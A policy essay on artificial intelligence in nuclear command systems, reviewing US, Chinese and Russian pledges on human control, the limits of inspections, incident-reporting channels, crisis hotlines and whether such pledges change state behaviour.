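Another approach is to limit what the learned part of a system can do. Simple, fixed software could let a classifier add a comment to an alert but prevent it from deleting the alert, altering the sensor readings or sending an order. Engineers could certify the fixed software once and then retrain the classifier without proving those limits again. However, the classifier's comments could still be wrong and persuasive, so each new version would need new exercises with the officers who had to judge those comments.

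## What have the rival powers agreed about AI and nuclear weapons?

However well the United States tests its own software, a false warning in a Russian or Chinese command centre could still lead to an attack on it. Each of the three countries therefore has reason to care how the others use AI in their nuclear forces. So far the United States and China have agreed on little beyond the principle that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. None of the commitments is a treaty:

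| Date | Who made it | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | Joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | The same point in each government's account of their meeting | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
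| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Non-binding resolution | Human control of nuclear command systems that use AI |
| September 2026 | United States and China | Separate lists of summit results | Regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Spoken remarks on American television | Human involvement in military decisions |

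### From the 2022 paper to the UN vote

The 2022 paper contains the broadest promise. Its wording nearly matches that of the American posture review published later that year, so it covers and omits the same things. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar statement.

China made a partial commitment in November 2024. After Biden and Xi met in Lima, both governments reported that the leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision but not the information used to make it. If Xi ordered a launch because a Chinese warning program wrongly reported incoming missiles, China would not have broken the commitment. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, say that much work remains.

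The timing of the statement is encouraging, because four months earlier China had suspended official arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. China was apparently willing to agree on AI even while it refused to discuss its arsenal.

The General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 asked nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI, and to say so in their published policies. More than 110 countries voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against, and China abstained. The votes suggest that the nuclear powers prefer to write such rules themselves, outside a forum where countries without nuclear weapons hold most of the votes. Three of the four opponents had made much the same promise in 2022, so their votes do not show that they want software to order a launch.

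### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* They formally set it up during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), a list of results from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, puts the dialogue seventh. The two governments also agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

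The American list, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), differs slightly from the Chinese one. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it "in November 2026". The White House also wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text has "AI". Neither version of the AI agreement mentions nuclear weapons.

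The Chinese list ends with a more directly military promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw such working-level arrangements as an effort to make stable relations more durable.

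The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The second statement is narrower than the first, which would cover even a drone's choice of target, and it leaves open what counts as major. Either would presumably cover a nuclear launch, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons, and as Treasury Secretary he does not write military doctrine.

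China's written account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account attributes this to Xi alone and mentions no agreement on military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

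Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but American officials who want to hold China to a promise about nuclear weapons would do better to cite the Lima statement, because both governments published it.

### Russia's position

Putin approved a revised nuclear doctrine on November 19, 2024, three days after the Lima meeting. It reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the President and does not mention AI. It lists reliable information that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, so a Russian President could act on a warning before anything had exploded. The doctrine would also permit a system like Perimeter, because a President who authorised retaliation in advance would still have made the decision.

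Russia has argued in papers submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons that existing international law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In 2024, Russia and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution on military AI.

These documents contain no Russian promise to the United States on AI comparable to China's, even though Russia has far more nuclear weapons than China and is the only one of the three countries known to have built a largely automated system for retaliation. But they do not show that Russia plans to automate a launch.

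### Why inspections would not settle the matter

Until inspections stopped, New START's verification worked because missiles are large, few and hard to move unseen. Satellites could count silos, and inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried.

If a country secretly put extra warheads on 20 of its 100 missiles, inspectors who checked ten missiles at random would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. If it hid a forbidden program in one of 250 command systems, roughly the number in the American NC3 by some estimates, inspectors who checked ten at random would have only a 4 per cent chance of picking the right one. Cheating with warheads has to be widespread to make much military difference, but a single program could be enough to automate a launch.

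Finding the right computer might not help inspectors either, because they could not confirm which program officers would run in a war. They could use a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, to confirm that a program was the same one they had examined a year earlier. But after they left, a technician could install a different version, or change a setting so that an alert that used to wait for an officer's approval went straight to the next machine.

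Inspectors would also need to know how warnings reach the leader, which links carry launch orders and what happens when those links fail. An enemy could use the same information to plan an attack on the command system. If American engineers learned how a Chinese classifier distinguished missiles from harmless objects, they could design a missile that it would classify as harmless. China would have particular reason to refuse inspections, since it has long relied on secrecy to protect a smaller arsenal.

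Perimeter's history suggests that such uncertainty can last for decades. The Soviet Union tested the system four decades ago, and retired Russian officers still disagree in public about whether it is on duty and whether people make the final decision.

### Declarations without inspectors

A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch might hold without inspections, because most leaders do not want to give up that decision and would have little to gain by breaking the ban. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a system that could do this, but have not formally committed to renouncing it. A joint declaration by the United States, China and Russia would be a modest next step, and would give Russia a text that it had itself agreed to follow.

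The best precedent dates from 1991, when Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Both countries carried out much of what they promised, though American officials later accused Russia of failing to finish. It helped that both governments wanted to secure those weapons while the Soviet Union was falling apart. Neither the United States nor China has such an urgent reason to limit AI in warning or planning, where each may expect benefits.

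Perry World House still thinks that agreement may be easier on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. It has a new project to find measures that Beijing and different leaders in Washington might both accept. Broader nuclear agreement has been hard to reach. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without agreement, even on a draft that its chair had cut back to the treaty's most basic principles.

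### Agreeing on what the words mean

The American and Chinese governments use different names for AI in their September lists. They also use "strategic stability" differently. For nuclear specialists, it means that no country has a strong reason to strike first. Xi uses it for a whole relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", which includes trade. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found that the phrase meant different things in each. Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

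Ambiguous wording helps leaders end a summit on good terms, but it is less useful to an officer who must decide whether a program is allowed. If American officials think "human control" covers the warning a President receives and Chinese officials think it covers only the launch order, each side could accuse the other of cheating while believing it had kept its own promise.

In 2015 the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT published a glossary of nuclear terms in a project led by China. The project shows that China will take part in work on shared definitions, though it did not slow any country's weapons programmes. A similar glossary for AI could define "decision support", "automated launch" and "AI incident".

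A list of permitted and forbidden uses might be more practical, because the governments would not first have to agree on what counts as AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* takes this approach, with an American and a Chinese author discussing acceptable uses in national security. The list could include Sisson's rule that only people may start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. The victim might detect such an attack, whereas outsiders cannot detect a program running inside a rival's bunker. But the victim could not easily tell whether a person had ordered the attack.

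The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (*Arms Control Today*, November 2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". For example, the three governments could promise that a person will approve each launch after a warning arrives, which would rule out advance approval of the kind Lowther and McGiffin propose. They could also promise that the two sources behind a warning will not depend on the same AI model. Outsiders could not check either promise, but officers and engineers would know what it required of them.

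### Sharing methods of testing

Governments could exchange their methods of testing AI without revealing the systems themselves. Perry World House points out that much military AI comes from private companies, so some standards and testing practices are already public. Negotiators could refer to these more easily than to a classified programme. The think tank also expects rules agreed now to stay relevant for years, because armed forces adopt new software slowly.

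Sharing safety ideas with an enemy has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks being fitted to American nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would do something similar. The United States gained from better Soviet locks because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans.

The same reasoning applies to false warnings. American engineers could describe how to test whether officers catch the AI's mistakes and can work without it, and they would not need to publish the results. Chinese engineers could run the same tests privately, and both countries would be safer if the tests exposed a fault.

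However, some test methods help an attacker as much as a defender. For example, a detailed test of whether decoys can fool a classifier also shows how to build decoys. Tests of how people use the software are probably safer to share than tests of the sensors. A country might also get bad test results and deploy the system anyway. The United States could do the same if its leaders believed that speed mattered more.

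### Reporting incidents

The new channel between the United States and China could be useful if the two governments decide what to report through it. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement that offers a model. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no expiry date and could cover a false alarm caused by AI, but it does not bind China.

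China accepts some kinds of nuclear notification. In 2009 it and Russia agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and they later extended the agreement. The United States and Russia have had a similar agreement since 1988. One between Washington and Beijing would reduce the number of real launches that a warning program had to identify without prior notice.

For AI, the two governments could start with events that both would want to know about quickly, such as an AI agent entering the other country's military network without authorisation, or a warning failure that causes visible military activity. In June 1980, a faulty chip led American bomber crews to start their engines. If the Soviet Union had noticed, a message explaining the fault might have kept Soviet officers from mistaking the activity for preparation for an attack.

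A government may not want to send such a message if it reveals that its warning system is broken, since an enemy could exploit the weakness. A government might also order a cyberattack and then claim that an AI agent had gone out of control. The recipient would have more reason to believe the message if the sender helped to stop the agent and supplied technical details that the recipient could check against its own records. The message would be even more convincing if it was sent before the recipient had discovered the intrusion.

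### Hotlines in a crisis

The Cold War hotline to which people have compared the AI channel was a teletype link, not a "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and its designers preferred text because speech left less time for thought and was easier to mistranslate. AI can now imitate a leader's voice, which is another reason to prefer text, although text also needs a secure way to confirm who sent it.

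The hotline was useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When American aircraft flew towards a US Navy ship that had come under attack, President Johnson used the link to explain the flights to Moscow before Soviet leaders could misread them. In the hypothetical Taiwan crisis described earlier, a similar message from China would at least have given American leaders a second explanation for the loss of their satellites.

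A hotline is much less useful once a warning system reports missiles in flight. A President with under ten minutes to decide would have to send a question, wait for a translation and an answer, and then judge whether the answer was true. Since an attacker would also deny the launch, a denial could at most give a President who already doubted the warning another reason to wait for radar.

The larger problem with China has been getting any answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The planned military memorandum would help most if it named the officers who must respond and set a time limit for doing so. Regular practice would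 also show both sides whether the link worked before they needed it.

### Do these pledges change anything?

Sceptics argue that governments have promised only to avoid something they did not want to do. A country that planned to keep people in charge would sign such a pledge, but so would one secretly building an automatic system, because no one could catch it.

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is more informative when a dishonest government is less likely to accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American analysts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival will keep people in charge. If 95 per cent of honest governments and 90 per cent of dishonest ones would sign a pledge, a signature should raise the analysts' estimate only to 51 per cent. If the pledge also required joint exercises and prompt incident reports, and 95 per cent of honest governments but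 only 30 per cent of dishonest ones would accept those terms, a signature should raise the estimate to 76 per cent.

Past agreements give the sceptics some support. In 1994 the United States and Russia announced that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other, and the United States and China made a similar announcement in 1998. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and no outsider could check whether they had. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them.

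American policy on AI has also moved ahead, while the pledges have stayed the same. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a July speech to Nobel laureates by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the STRATCOM commander as saying in March that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to analyse "vast data streams". This is stronger than Cotton's language a year earlier, when he spoke of bridging a gap. The quotation does not show whether any of this software handles nuclear warnings, but the pledges would allow it as long as people stayed involved at the critical steps. Kimball worries that faster processing will weaken human oversight of both decisions and the plans behind them.

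Supporters of the pledges reply that leaders' statements influence what happens inside a government. An officer who objects to an automatic system can cite the pledges, a lawyer can ask whether a new program complies, and a procurement office can turn the principle into a contract requirement. These effects require officials willing to raise the question and superiors willing to listen, but not a foreign inspector.

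It is difficult to tell whether the American promise or the view behind it came first. The 2022 paper described the promise as consistent with long-standing policy, so it probably recorded an existing view more than it changed one. But Cotton later repeated the posture review's version of the promise to Congress under a different President, which gave Congress a standard against which to question STRATCOM's plans.

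Evidence from China would be a better test of the argument, because the Lima statement was China's first joint commitment on the subject with the United States. If the pledge is shaping Chinese forces, signs might appear in military textbooks, defence white papers or requests to suppliers. But China has published little about how its nuclear command system works, and outsiders do not know whether its engineers have received any instructions because of what Xi agreed to in Lima.
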